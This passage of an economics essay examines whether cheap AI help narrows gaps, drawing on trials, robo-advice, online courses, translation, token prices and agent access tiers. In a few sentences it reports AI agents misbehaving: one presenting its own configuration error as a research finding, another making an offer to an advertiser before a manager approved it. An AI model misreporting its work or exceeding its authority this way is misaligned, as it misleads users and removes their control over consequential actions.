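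Strong and weak performers had asked for much the same help. Otis and colleagues trained a model to tell them apart by their questions, and it did no better than guessing. The advice they received was also similar, with about 24 suggestions for the average owner, but they differed in which suggestions they carried out. When describing changes to their business, about 51 percent of weak performers with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 39 percent of those in the control group. Strong performers more often described changes that suited their own business. One found other sources of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé. This part of the analysis was exploratory and relied on the owners' own descriptions, so it is weaker evidence than the trial's main results.

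The assistant made asking for advice nearly free and almost effortless. But the owner still had to choose among two dozen plausible suggestions, and the assistant couldn't help much with that because it had only the information the owner had typed. An owner who followed bad advice bore the loss. For example, a shop that cuts its prices without attracting more customers earns less.

The Nigerian specialists spent months inside a firm and did the marketing themselves, while the Kenyan owners who used the assistant still had to do all the work. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the Nigerian consultants also mostly gave advice, and their clients grew. But each of those firms got 88 hours of a consultant's attention, enough to learn how a business works. The Nigerian firms were also richer, their results cover two years instead of two months, and the Kenyan owners used a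 model from 2023. An agent that could read a shop's accounts and run its advertising would have more in common with the Nigerian specialist.

### How far AI lowers the overhead

Unlike Gwern's free helper, AI answers at once, takes jobs of any size and can read a folder of documents in the time it takes a person to open one. A question that takes 20 seconds to ask may well be worth putting to a chatbot even if it isn't worth emailing to a free helper who will reply tomorrow. Gwern's test can therefore make AI look less useful than it is, especially for small tasks.

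Explaining a task has become easier. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question only when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the company's tool for programmers, it can work on other parts of a task while it waits for a reply, and it can keep notes through a long job, which partly makes up for the amnesia. These are the company's claims about its own product, but they cover much of what Gwern wanted in 2024. An agent still can't look up what its user hasn't decided, such as whether to invite 40 guests or 200 to a wedding.

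Waiting for the work matters less than explaining it, because the buyer can do something else in the meantime. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a computer-use test, down from 75 minutes for an earlier model. It scored 72.6 percent, including credit for partly finished work, so somebody would still have had to find and complete the unfinished parts.

Checking has proved harder to get rid of. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on 11 tasks from their own employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65 percent of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee, but Hong's team would have rejected or revised every one of those results if a colleague had submitted it. In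 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newest models still didn't meet the standard.

A draft that needs revising can still save hours, and the 65 percent figure doesn't measure how many. Epoch's tasks also aren't typical of what households need. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work than on open-ended work, and filling in a form is among the most clearly defined kinds of work. They had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because a model usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates making such charts.

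The remaining mistakes can be hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models for Epoch, it set their output limit too low, and 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who didn't know how such experiments work could easily have believed it. Mollick likewise finds that the models' weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. An expert might need only minutes to find a flaw that a beginner could miss after an hour. Better AI could therefore reduce the work of checking most for people who already know the subject.

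An agent's mistakes can also do more harm than a chatbot's, because an agent that misreads a tax form can submit it, while a chatbot can only give bad advice. When OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes was 2.4 percent for Astra and 22 percent for the earlier model. Astra also waits for the user's approval before consequential decisions, which prevents some losses but takes up some of the time the user was trying to save.

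Delegating to AI can protect privacy in one way and reduce it in another. Someone in debt may rather show their bank statements to an AI than to an assistant they see every week. But the company that runs the AI may receive those statements, and Gwern refused to send an AI provider the contents of his computer, even to get better help. OpenAI offers a service in which it retains no data, but only to eligible customers of its API, which developers use to build the model into their own software. An ordinary subscriber who wants an agent to handle their bills has to trust the company with data it may keep.

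Even when delegating takes little effort, people have to discover what to delegate. In an experiment with 515 high-growth startups, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, showed some of the firms how others had reorganised their work around AI. The firms that saw these examples found 44 percent more uses for AI than the rest. Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, takes this as evidence that profiting from AI depends mainly on how firms organise their work, and much less on access. The experiment can't show how much access matters, because the startups were on a business accelerator programme and probably all had access. But it supports Gwern's claim that firms overlook uses for help they already have.

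It also worked better than the Nigerian marketplace, where better information led to no extra hiring. One likely reason is that a startup could try a new use for AI right away, while a Nigerian owner who had found a good accountant still had to hire one.

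## Earlier automated services and whom they reached

Before chatbots, software had made some kinds of cognitive labour nearly free. By the mid-2010s, people could have a program manage their savings, take free courses from Harvard and MIT, and search a foreign online shop in their own language. Researchers recorded who used these services, and their findings are a better guide than prices to who benefits when cognitive labour becomes cheap.

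### Automated investment advice

Financial advisers often charge a percentage of the money they manage, so the fee from a small account doesn't cover their time. Only 8 percent of American advisers served households with less than $100,000 to invest, according to InvestmentNews' *71% of U.S. households fall below the $100,000 asset threshold for advisers* (2016). A robo-adviser does the adviser's job with software that asks clients about their age, income, savings and attitude to risk, picks a mix of investment funds to suit the answers, and keeps the mix in balance without further instructions.

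Most robo-advisers also turned small savers away at first. In July 2015 Wealthfront, then the largest independent one in the United States, cut its minimum deposit from $5,000 to $500. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, calculate that 37 percent of Americans couldn't have met the old minimum even with all their cash and financial investments. Wealthfront charged no management fee on accounts under $10,000, so for small savers the minimum was the main obstacle.

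Reher and Sokolinski used the company's records to compare clients who joined before and after the cut. People with liquid assets between $1,000 and $42,000, the second and third fifths of the American wealth distribution, made up about 15 percent of existing clients and 31 percent of new ones. The effect was larger for those with under $6,000 than for those with more. The top two fifths still supplied around 70 percent of new clients. The poorest fifth, who had less than $1,000, did not join before or after the cut.

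Before the cut, more than half of the clients in the middle group had deposited exactly $5,000, which suggests that many of them would have preferred to deposit less. After the cut, most new clients from this group deposited less than that. The cut removed the barrier for people with modest savings, but not for people with almost none. For someone with $800 in the bank, the new $500 minimum is still more than 60 percent of their savings.

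The newcomers probably gained from joining. Reher and Sokolinski compared robo-advised portfolios with those that similar people managed for themselves, and found that the software spread risk much better. They estimate the average benefit at 0.8 percent of lifetime consumption. The estimate was 1.7 percent for people over 55 but only 0.6 percent for those under 35, many of whom would have saved $5,000 eventually anyway. These are forecasts from a model, not returns that clients earned. Many of the clients had owned shares before, so Reher and Sokolinski expect that fewer people in the general population would sign up, though those who did might gain more.

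A decade later, Wealthfront's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, describes its clients as "primarily digital-native high earners" with an average of about $66,000 on the platform. A few large accounts can raise an average, so many clients may still be small savers. Some of the small savers of 2015 may also have become high earners, as the company hoped when it cut the minimum.

Investing in general has not spread very far. *Investors in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025) reports that 34 percent of American adults held investments outside retirement accounts in 2024, up from 30 percent in 2015. About 52 percent of the investors surveyed had a college degree, compared with 34 percent of all adults. Among people under 35, the proportion who invest rose to 32 percent in 2021 and then fell back to 26 percent. Most adults still don't invest outside retirement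 accounts, despite cheap automated advice, though the survey covers every kind of investing and so can't isolate the effect of robo-advisers.

### Free university courses

In 2012, companies and universities began to promote massive open online courses, or MOOCs, as a way to bring elite teaching to people without access to it. Anyone with an internet connection could watch the lectures and have a computer mark their exercises. MOOCs removed tuition fees and admissions, the most obvious barriers to a course at Harvard.

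*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed six years of courses that Harvard and MIT offered on edX, the platform they had founded. The data cover 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people. About half of those who registered for a course never opened it. Of those who opened one in 2017–18, 3 percent passed. The pass rate was 15 percent among people who had said they intended to finish, and 46 percent among those who had paid for a certificate. Six years of work on the courses had not improved these rates much.

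Some of the 97 percent who don't finish a free course may still get what they wanted, such as two lectures on a topic they need for work. But a person without a degree who hopes to show an employer what they have learned generally has to finish.

The learners were also better off than the people the courses were supposed to reach. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente cite earlier studies that found MOOCs drew learners disproportionately from affluent countries and neighbourhoods, and that better-off learners were more likely to finish. In 2017–18, countries that the United Nations rates as very highly developed, with roughly a fifth of the world's people, supplied 56 percent of enrolments and 69 percent of certificates. In the data in *The MOOC Pivot*, those countries account for about 62 percent of the growth in enrolments between the first year and the peak in 2015–16, although the paper describes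 the growth in participation as almost entirely confined to the richest countries.

The same data allow a comparison of how often enrolments led to a certificate:

| Development level of the learner's country | Certificates per 100 enrolments, 2012–13 | Certificates per 100 enrolments, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| High | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Low | 6.3 | 0.5 |

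In the first year, people who enrolled from the least developed countries were slightly more likely than anyone else to earn a certificate. Five years later, learners from those countries were only about a third as likely to earn one as learners from the most developed countries. One probable reason is that certificates stopped being free. In 2013–14 learners earned about 60,000 certificates, although fewer than 7,000 people had paid for the certificate track. In 2017–18 they earned about 21,000, almost the same as the number of paying learners who passed. The early learners from poor countries may also have been unusually determined. Even so, their results suggest that people in poor countries could cope with the courses.

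Researchers tried to help more people finish online courses. The Harvard Gazette (2020) describes a trial of five short exercises, such as a survey to help students plan their study, with a quarter of a million students in about 250 edX courses. The researchers expected medium to large benefits, but the results fell well short.

By then the platforms were turning to customers who could pay. In 2018 edX became the last of the major MOOC providers to announce online master's degrees. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente give the example of a $22,000 online MBA from the University of Illinois. Such degrees cost a half or a quarter as much as typical American online equivalents, mostly because classes are larger and students have less contact with teachers. This saves money for professionals who were going to buy a degree anyway. But students from poor families tend to do worse online, and the research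 that Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente review suggests that advisers and tutors help them most. Software had made lectures nearly free but had not replaced this support, which AI tutors are now meant to provide.

Their verdict that MOOCs would mainly serve people who were already educated now looks too pessimistic. Athey and Palikot (2024), in *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market*, studied more than 800,000 people who had completed technology or business courses on the rival platform Coursera between September 2022 and March 2023. Most lived in developing countries and had no college degree. Harvard and MIT's edX courses had fewer than 300,000 completions in the five years to May 2018, though Coursera's courses may have been shorter or easier. The Coursera figure doesn't show how many people gave up, but even a low completion rate can produce many graduates when enough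 people enrol.

### Machine translation on eBay

When shoppers in Latin America searched eBay in Spanish, the website used Microsoft's Bing Translator to match their searches to English listings from American sellers. In 2014 eBay switched to its own translation system. The service stayed free, so only its quality changed. Language experts judged 90 percent of the new Spanish listing titles acceptable, up from 82 percent, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*.

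This modest improvement had a surprisingly large effect. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, compared American eBay exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with those to other countries in the six months before and after the change. They estimate that the new system increased the number of items sold by 17.5 percent. Revenue rose by only 13.1 percent because average prices fell slightly, perhaps because more American sellers competed for the same customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that buyers gained more than sellers.

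Their published estimate is lower, at 10.9 percent. It uses a different method, comparing listings with long titles to listings with short ones, because better translation should matter more when there are more words to translate. The 17.5 percent figure also includes the effect of better search. An appendix to the published version, *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), reports similar results for trade between other countries. British exports on eBay to France, Italy and Spain rose by 13.9 percent, and exports from English-speaking countries to Russia by 17.1 percent, although the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea make the Russian figure less reliable.

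The benefits were greatest where language had been the biggest obstacle. In the 2018 estimates for Latin America, sales rose by 18.7 percent for products that need a proper description, such as antiques and clothes, and by about 12.5 percent for standardised products such as phones and books. Goods under $10 gained more than expensive ones, since few people will take the trouble to read a foreign listing for something that cheap.

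Inexperienced buyers increased their purchases by 17.6 percent, while those who had spent at least $2,500 on eBay in the previous year increased theirs by about 11.5 percent. The experienced buyers may have known more English or already used other translation tools. This is levelling, but only among eBay's customers. Inexperienced buyers aren't necessarily poor, and people without internet access, a means of payment or money to spend gained nothing.

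### How much the user has to do

Shoppers in the region got the translation system whether or not they knew it existed, and they didn't have to change how they shopped. A robo-adviser required a decision and a deposit but very little afterwards, and 98 percent of Wealthfront's new clients kept their accounts open until the study ended, about eight months after the cut. A free course required weeks of effort, and most people dropped out. The services differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove that effort was the reason, but two randomised trials tested what happens when a company takes a chore away from its users.

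One of them was also on eBay. Sellers who wanted to export had to work out customs forms and shipping for each country, and many small ones didn't bother. Under a new programme, they could send their exports to a warehouse in Kentucky, where another company handled the paperwork and onward shipping. eBay invited a random 20 percent of its active American users to join early. Exports rose by 2.7 percent among the invited sellers, including those who never joined, according to a World Bank blog post on the trial. These sellers had been exporting an average of only $165 of goods each, so the increase was less than $5 per seller. But Hui reports in *Facilitating inclusive global trade* that all of it came from small sellers, who either began to export or reached countries they hadn't sold to before. Large sellers could presumably already handle customs forms, so the help made little difference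 to them.

In the other trial, by Athey and Palikot, some Coursera learners who had just finished a course were encouraged to post their certificate on LinkedIn and given an easier way to do it. This raised the proportion who shared it by 17 percentage points, and by more among people whose profiles suggested weaker job prospects. More people then viewed the certificates. The encouragement worked much better than edX's planning exercises had. One likely reason is that sharing a certificate takes a minute, whereas a student with a good study plan still has to do all the studying.

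In both trials, removing a small chore helped people who were behind more than people who were ahead. But the participants had already done most of the work themselves, since the sellers had goods to sell and the learners had passed a course. A chatbot that responds only when asked is more like the free courses in this respect, while AI built into a website that people already use is more like eBay's translation.

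An automatic service can also reach only people who use the product it is built into. Reuter (2022), in comments on the robo-adviser study, points out that most middle-class households could get robo-advice only for their taxable accounts, which were much smaller than their workplace retirement plans. Building it into those plans would reach many employees who would never open an investment account themselves. It would still miss most people with little wealth, because in 2016 only 26 percent of those in the bottom three fifths had any retirement support from an employer.

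## What AI help costs and who uses it

An AI model can write a letter for a few cents, while a freelancer would charge several dollars. An agent that works for three hours, however, can cost hundreds of dollars. Most users pay nothing because they use a chatbot's free version. Subscribers get better models and can use them more, and a few models are unavailable even to people who could pay for them.

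### Tokens and the cost of a task

AI companies charge software developers by the token. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines a token as the smallest unit of text that a model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Developers pay more for output tokens, which the model generates, than for input tokens, which they send to it.

The table gives list prices from late 2026. The last column is the cost of a letter that requires the model to read 10,000 tokens of documents and write 2,000. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models are open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without paying DeepSeek. Frontier models are the most capable available at the time.

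| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (cheap, open-weight) | $0.22 | $0.66 | 0.4 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (larger, open-weight) | $0.66 | $1.98 | 1.1 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI's everyday model) | $2 | $10 | 4 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (frontier) | $8 | $40 | 16 cents |

DeepSeek's figures are its off-peak rates from September. The rates double on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, so an office in Shanghai pays the higher rate for most of its working day, while one in New York pays the off-peak rate for all of its working day.

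These sums assume that the model starts writing the answer at once. Reasoning models first work through the problem in text that the user usually doesn't see but still pays for. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that, in the benchmark runs it covers, a median of 94.7 percent of spending on generated tokens went on this hidden reasoning. At that rate, the frontier letter would cost about $1.60 instead of 16 cents. A real letter would probably cost less, since reasoning takes a smaller share of the spending when the answer is long or the user sets the model to reason less.

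The number of tokens a model uses can affect the cost of a task more than the price per token. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had several OpenAI models draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The cheapest GPT-6.2 drawing cost 2.4 cents and the most expensive cost 88.7 cents. OpenAI had just cut the price of Astra's tokens by a fifth, but at the highest effort setting the new version's drawing cost 40 percent more than the old version's because it used more tokens. Using the next setting down nearly halved the cost. Each figure comes from a single drawing, so the exact figures mean little, but they show why a cut in the token price may not lower the user's bill.

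### Why long agent tasks are expensive

An agent rereads its history at each step, so each step costs more the longer it works. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or advising on the buyout of a company. The third hour accounted for 51 percent of the estimated spending but only 21 percent of the solutions.

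The average cost per task ranged from $3.71 for Hunyuan hy4, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, to $397 for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's best model. Astra solved 37 tasks and hy4 solved 15. Most of the money went on failed tasks. Astra cost an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on those it didn't. Including failures, the cost per solved task was $838 for Astra and $19 for hy4. Several of the researchers work for Tencent, though they based their estimates on public list prices.

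The estimates are too high for anyone whose provider offers caching, which lowers the price of having a model reread text it has already processed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's cached input at $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. In the study by Li and colleagues, Astra used about 39 million tokens per task, nearly all of them input. At the cached price Willison gives for Astra, $1 per million tokens, the bill could fall from $397 to around $40.

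In a smaller project, *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) used an agent to match classical texts with their translations. The agent's usage cost about $2, and would have cost $8.30 without caching. The most thorough version of the process, which included an audit of the results, cost at most about $6 for all 452 texts. Jobs like this cost very little because each text is short and the instructions stay the same.

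An agent that solves a task for $397 costs as much as ten hours of an American professional's work at $40 an hour, or 66 hours of a Bangladeshi freelancer's at $6. If the task would take a person three days, the agent is cheaper than the American but more expensive than the Bangladeshi. Token prices are roughly the same everywhere but wages vary, so buyers in rich countries save the most by using an agent instead of a local worker.

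### Failed attempts and checking

The buyer also has to check each attempt, and pays for the ones that fail. If failures are spotted and the job starts again, the average cost of a usable result is:

(tokens × price + checking time × value of the buyer's time) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose checking the letter takes 15 minutes. A frontier model gets it right 80 percent of the time, and a cheap one 40 percent.

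| | Frontier model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one attempt | 16 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Cost of a usable letter if the buyer's hour is worth $40 | $12.70 | $25.01 |
| Cost of a usable letter if the buyer's hour is worth $6 | $2.08 | $3.76 |

The frontier model's tokens cost over 40 times as much, but the model is cheaper overall for both buyers because it wastes less of their time. Making its tokens free would save each buyer only 20 cents. For short tasks like this, someone on a low wage loses more from being limited to a weak model than from paying for a good one's tokens. The result reverses for long agent tasks, where the tokens can cost more than the time spent checking the output.

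Real projects show the same costs. Agents in *AutoDataBench* (2026) wrote training tasks for other AI models, and a usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, including rejected attempts. Two models scored almost the same, but one cost 2.3 times as much per usable task. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes engineers who ran agents on their own small device. Labour was their largest cost and electricity their smallest. Before they could compare any results, they had to write a checking program, set fixed criteria and prevent each run from accessing another's answers.

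Trying again doesn't help if the agent has already done something it can't undo. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over a working day in simulated companies where other AI models played their colleagues. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 84 percent of tasks in at least one of three runs but only 50 percent in all three. In two runs as a TV programming director, it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read the email.

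Having a second AI check the work could save the buyer time, but it may miss many failures. When Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without giving them the checklist, four missed more than half of the failed runs. Professionals who did the same jobs alone were also unreliable, fully passing only 6 percent of their workdays, although they were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran at eight times normal speed.

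### How fast the price is falling

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The study, written for Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a 75 percent score on a PhD-level science test cost $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

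Altman's estimate of a thousandfold fall in about 16 months is much steeper than this average, which would give roughly a 30-fold fall over that time. But he was talking about a hard problem that AI had only recently learned to solve, and prices fall fastest for problems like that. Roodman and Bye put the initial rate at about 75-fold a year, slowing to less than fivefold a year after two years. Prices may fall faster at first partly because a company can charge a premium for a new ability until its competitors catch up.

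*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a far slower fall in prices, about 40 percent a year. Its index covers January 2025 to July 2026 and measures the posted price per token across the whole market, adjusted for how capable the models are. Epoch tracks only the cheapest model that can reach a given score, so its estimate applies to a buyer who always switches to that model. In Zhu's data, the average price of the models on sale rose slightly, and buyers gained only because newer models were more capable for similar money. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

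The price of an individual model can also rise. In April 2026, according to Willison, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens for V4 Flash. By September the off-peak output price had more than doubled.

The evidence is weakest on the price per completed task, which matters most to a buyer who wants a finished job. Zhu's data don't establish that this price has fallen. But they cover few models and rely on token counts from a single point in time, so they can't rule out the large fall that Epoch's researchers report. Epoch's tests use questions with definite answers, and nobody has to approve the result before using it. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expected the price of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly, because it also includes retries and paying the person who signs off.

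Another commenter asked how much of the fall in token prices comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. Heavy users of subscriptions do seem to get a good deal. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that agents run on subscriptions got usage worth about $1,200 a week at list prices. List prices include a profit margin, so this doesn't show that the provider lost money on the subscriptions. But if plans became stricter, individuals who rely on them would face a large price rise even while token prices fell.

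### What a subscription costs at different wages

Most individuals use a free version or pay a monthly fee, so they never see a token price. For someone who earns $40 an hour, a $20 plan costs half an hour's pay, or about 0.3 percent of full-time monthly earnings. At $6 an hour, it costs 3 hours 20 minutes' pay, or about 2 percent. Someone who earns $2 an hour, like the median worker on Mechanical Turk, has to work ten hours for it.

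The plan is still a bargain for all three compared with human help. Twenty dollars would buy a little over three hours from an online freelancer at $6 an hour, or less than half an hour of an American professional's time at $50. But poor buyers have to find the cash every month before they know what they will get out of it. Some of the Kenyan businesses in the WhatsApp trial made about $15 a month, so a $20 plan would have cost them more than they earned.

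Light and heavy users on a flat-fee plan also pay the same price. Someone who asks a few questions a week pays for far more than they need. Running agents all day makes the price per task very low, so people who know how to keep an agent busy pay the least for each task.

### Free, paid, premium and restricted

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) divide unequal access to AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, tools and disposition. Disposition matters because an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Quantity is how many agents someone can run. The framework is useful because AI companies can narrow one of these gaps while another grows. For example, a better free chatbot improves quality for poor users,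 while richer users widen the gap in quantity by running more agents.

Availability depends on more than price. When Anthropic launched its fifth generation of models, its most capable ones, Mythos, had the same token prices as its Fable models: $10 for input and $50 for output. But Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in July 2026 that only a small number of trusted organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic restricts it because its strong skills in cybersecurity and biology could help someone carry out an attack or build a weapon. Security and life-science teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, but ordinary people can't buy access.

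Governments can also cut off access. Anthropic took Fable offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026 under US export controls, according to Axios. Sharp and colleagues warn that governments might also let foreigners buy only weaker versions of domestic agents. They point out that interruptions do the most harm to people with few alternatives, who are likely to depend on agents most. During a three-week outage, a law firm would still have its lawyers, but someone who used AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer would have no one to turn to. Open-weight models offer some protection, since no company can switch off a copy that someone else runs, but running a large one takes expensive hardware and technical skill.

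The quality of AI help depends mostly on which plan a person has. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to users of its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The free plan wasn't on the list. Anthropic likewise offers Fable 5.2 on its paid plans, and developers can pay double for a version that runs up to 2.5 times faster.

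The best model isn't always worth the extra money. Anthropic recommends the less advanced Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested models on long AI research tasks in mid-2026. The top model scored 0.790 at an average of $89.90 per task, and another scored 0.772 at $16.50. The top model therefore cost more than five times as much for a score about 2 percent higher.

Money most directly affects how much AI someone can use. Anthropic reports that in its tests Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents, copies that each take part of a job. A person on a cheap plan soon reaches a usage limit, while a company that pays by the token can keep adding agents for as long as they are worth the cost. Sharp and colleagues compare this to directing a workforce rather than owning a better tool. The advantage has limits, because very similar agents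 tend to duplicate each other's work, and in the research Sharp and colleagues review, the returns to adding more of them can fall sharply. Several weak but varied agents can also beat one strong one, which gives users of cheap models a way to catch up.

They expect the market to make basic agents widely available, but access to the most valuable uses to remain unequal. Companies give basic versions away to build a large user base, but earn more by reserving the best ones for customers who will pay. The same incentives led Wealthfront to drop its fee for small accounts. But a robo-adviser gave small and rich savers much the same portfolio software, whereas an AI company can profit from giving them different models. A weaker agent may also get its user a worse deal when it negotiates with a stronger one.

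### Who uses AI, and for what

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in July 2026, and more than 50 million of them, about one in 18, paid for it, according to Axios. The newest agents come first to paid plans, so this share roughly indicates how few people have them. Axios describes the people who run coding agents as a fraction of the paying minority. Free users can also get help with demanding work, such as a contract or a thesis, and some subscribers mainly want fewer limits.

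Nearly half of adults in the United States use chatbots, most commonly to look up basic information, which they could already do with a search engine. In surveys of chatbot use, a person who asks for a recipe and a programmer who leaves an agent to work overnight both count as users, although the programmer gets far more cognitive labour. It is therefore worth counting separately the people who have access, those who use it often and those who use it for demanding work. Each group is smaller than the one before.

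Many more people get AI help without looking for it, through search summaries and customer-service bots. eBay's translation system similarly helped shoppers who didn't know it existed. Such features spread the benefit widely, but the company that builds them decides what the help is for. A customer-service bot, for example, answers the customer's questions on the seller's behalf.

The gap between countries in basic use appears to be shrinking. Sharp and colleagues cite 2025 research by Chatterji and colleagues on the rapid growth of ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries, and attribute this growth partly to the chat interface. Anyone who can write a message can use it, whereas earlier AI tools needed technical skill. With free university courses, the gap between countries widened after certificates stopped being free. The same could happen with AI as more of its useful features move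 to paid plans. A $20 fee takes a far larger share of income in Nairobi than in New York, so the gap is probably wider among subscribers than among free users.

How much people benefit from the same model also depends on their skill. Axios argues that the most advanced users have spent hundreds of hours on trial and error with systems that change every few weeks, and that most people don't know what to do with frontier AI even where it is free. The Kenyan trial supports part of this, because owners with the same assistant and similar advice got very different results. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less as people become able to delegate complicated jobs in ordinary language. But it may remain just as hard to know which jobs are worth delegating.

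Some people choose not to use AI. In Pew Research Center polling cited by Axios, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and only 16 percent expected it to benefit society over the next 20 years. People who avoid AI because they distrust it don't lack access in the usual sense, but they may still fall behind colleagues who use it.

Axios compares the divide to the spread of electricity. In 1930 nearly 90 percent of American urban homes had electricity but only about 10 percent of farms did, because private companies saw little profit in running wires to scattered customers. Federal loans eventually paid to connect the farms. Basic AI spread much faster without such a programme because it costs little to offer a chatbot to one more person who already has a phone and an internet connection. But people with free access to a chatbot don't get the same AI as a paying company,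 whereas farms that were connected got the same electricity as city apartments.

### Whether a delay matters

If prices keep falling, people who can't afford today's best AI will be able to afford its equivalent fairly soon. If prices fell 13-fold each year, a $397 agent task would cost about $31 after one year and $2.35 after two. For someone who earns $6 an hour, that two-year drop would cut the price from 66 hours' pay to 24 minutes' pay. In 2025, the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier on several tests. On this view, richer users mainly pay to get the same capabilities sooner.

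A writer for Epoch AI doubts that advanced AI will stay expensive to run. New abilities often depend on letting a model think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses it. The writer agrees that this cost can be large at first, but argues that the price of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

The opposing argument is that the best models keep improving too. Someone who is always a year behind will eventually get what rich users have today, but by then rich users will have something better. How much this matters depends on how much each new model improves on the last, and recent improvements have been large. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test designed to measure economically valuable work, and that its predecessor scored 17.9 percent. A user one version behind could have gotten less than half as much of that work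 done.

Open-weight models can also be close to the frontier on one kind of task and far behind on another. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 0.757 in *Beyond Final Scores*, slightly below the leader. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model on the 77 three-hour tasks that Li and colleagues set later in the year, solved 17, compared with 37 for GPT-6 Astra. Falling prices help only with tasks that some affordable model can do, and 24 of the 77 were beyond every model tested, whatever its price.

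Delayed access to better models does little harm when the help only has to be good enough. A letter that correctly states a tenant's rights is just as useful if a better model could have written it more elegantly, and a year-old model will often be sufficient. The delay does far more harm when the result depends on being ahead of someone else, as when a company races a competitor to a patent or a security team has to find a flaw before an attacker does. Sharp and colleagues suggest that justice may require everyone to have agents of sufficient quality, even if some people have better ones or more of them. That standard works for the tenant's letter, but it wouldn't protect a smaller company from a rival whose agents are always a generation ahead.

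## Skill gaps when people do the same task with AI

Two people who use the same AI model at the same price can still produce work of very different quality. To find out whether AI narrows this gap, researchers give many people the same task, let some use AI, and compare the results. Most of these experiments have found that weaker workers gain more, but most used short tasks that AI could already do well. In some other settings, stronger workers gained more.

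### An experiment on education in Argentina

Studies of AI at work usually compare people in the same job. Employers have selected those people for similar abilities, so the studies miss much of the difference between people with and without higher education. To capture it, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 from survey panels in Argentina in late 2025. Of these, 520 had finished secondary school but completed less than half of a degree or similar course, and most had never started one. The other 654 had completed more than half, and most had graduated.

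Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria or a food delivery service, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Good answers earned up to about $18 in supermarket gift cards, more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage.

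The scores below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores varied among the less educated participants without AI. That group's average is set to zero. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Score with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the cause of the problem without AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
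| Found the cause of the problem with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |

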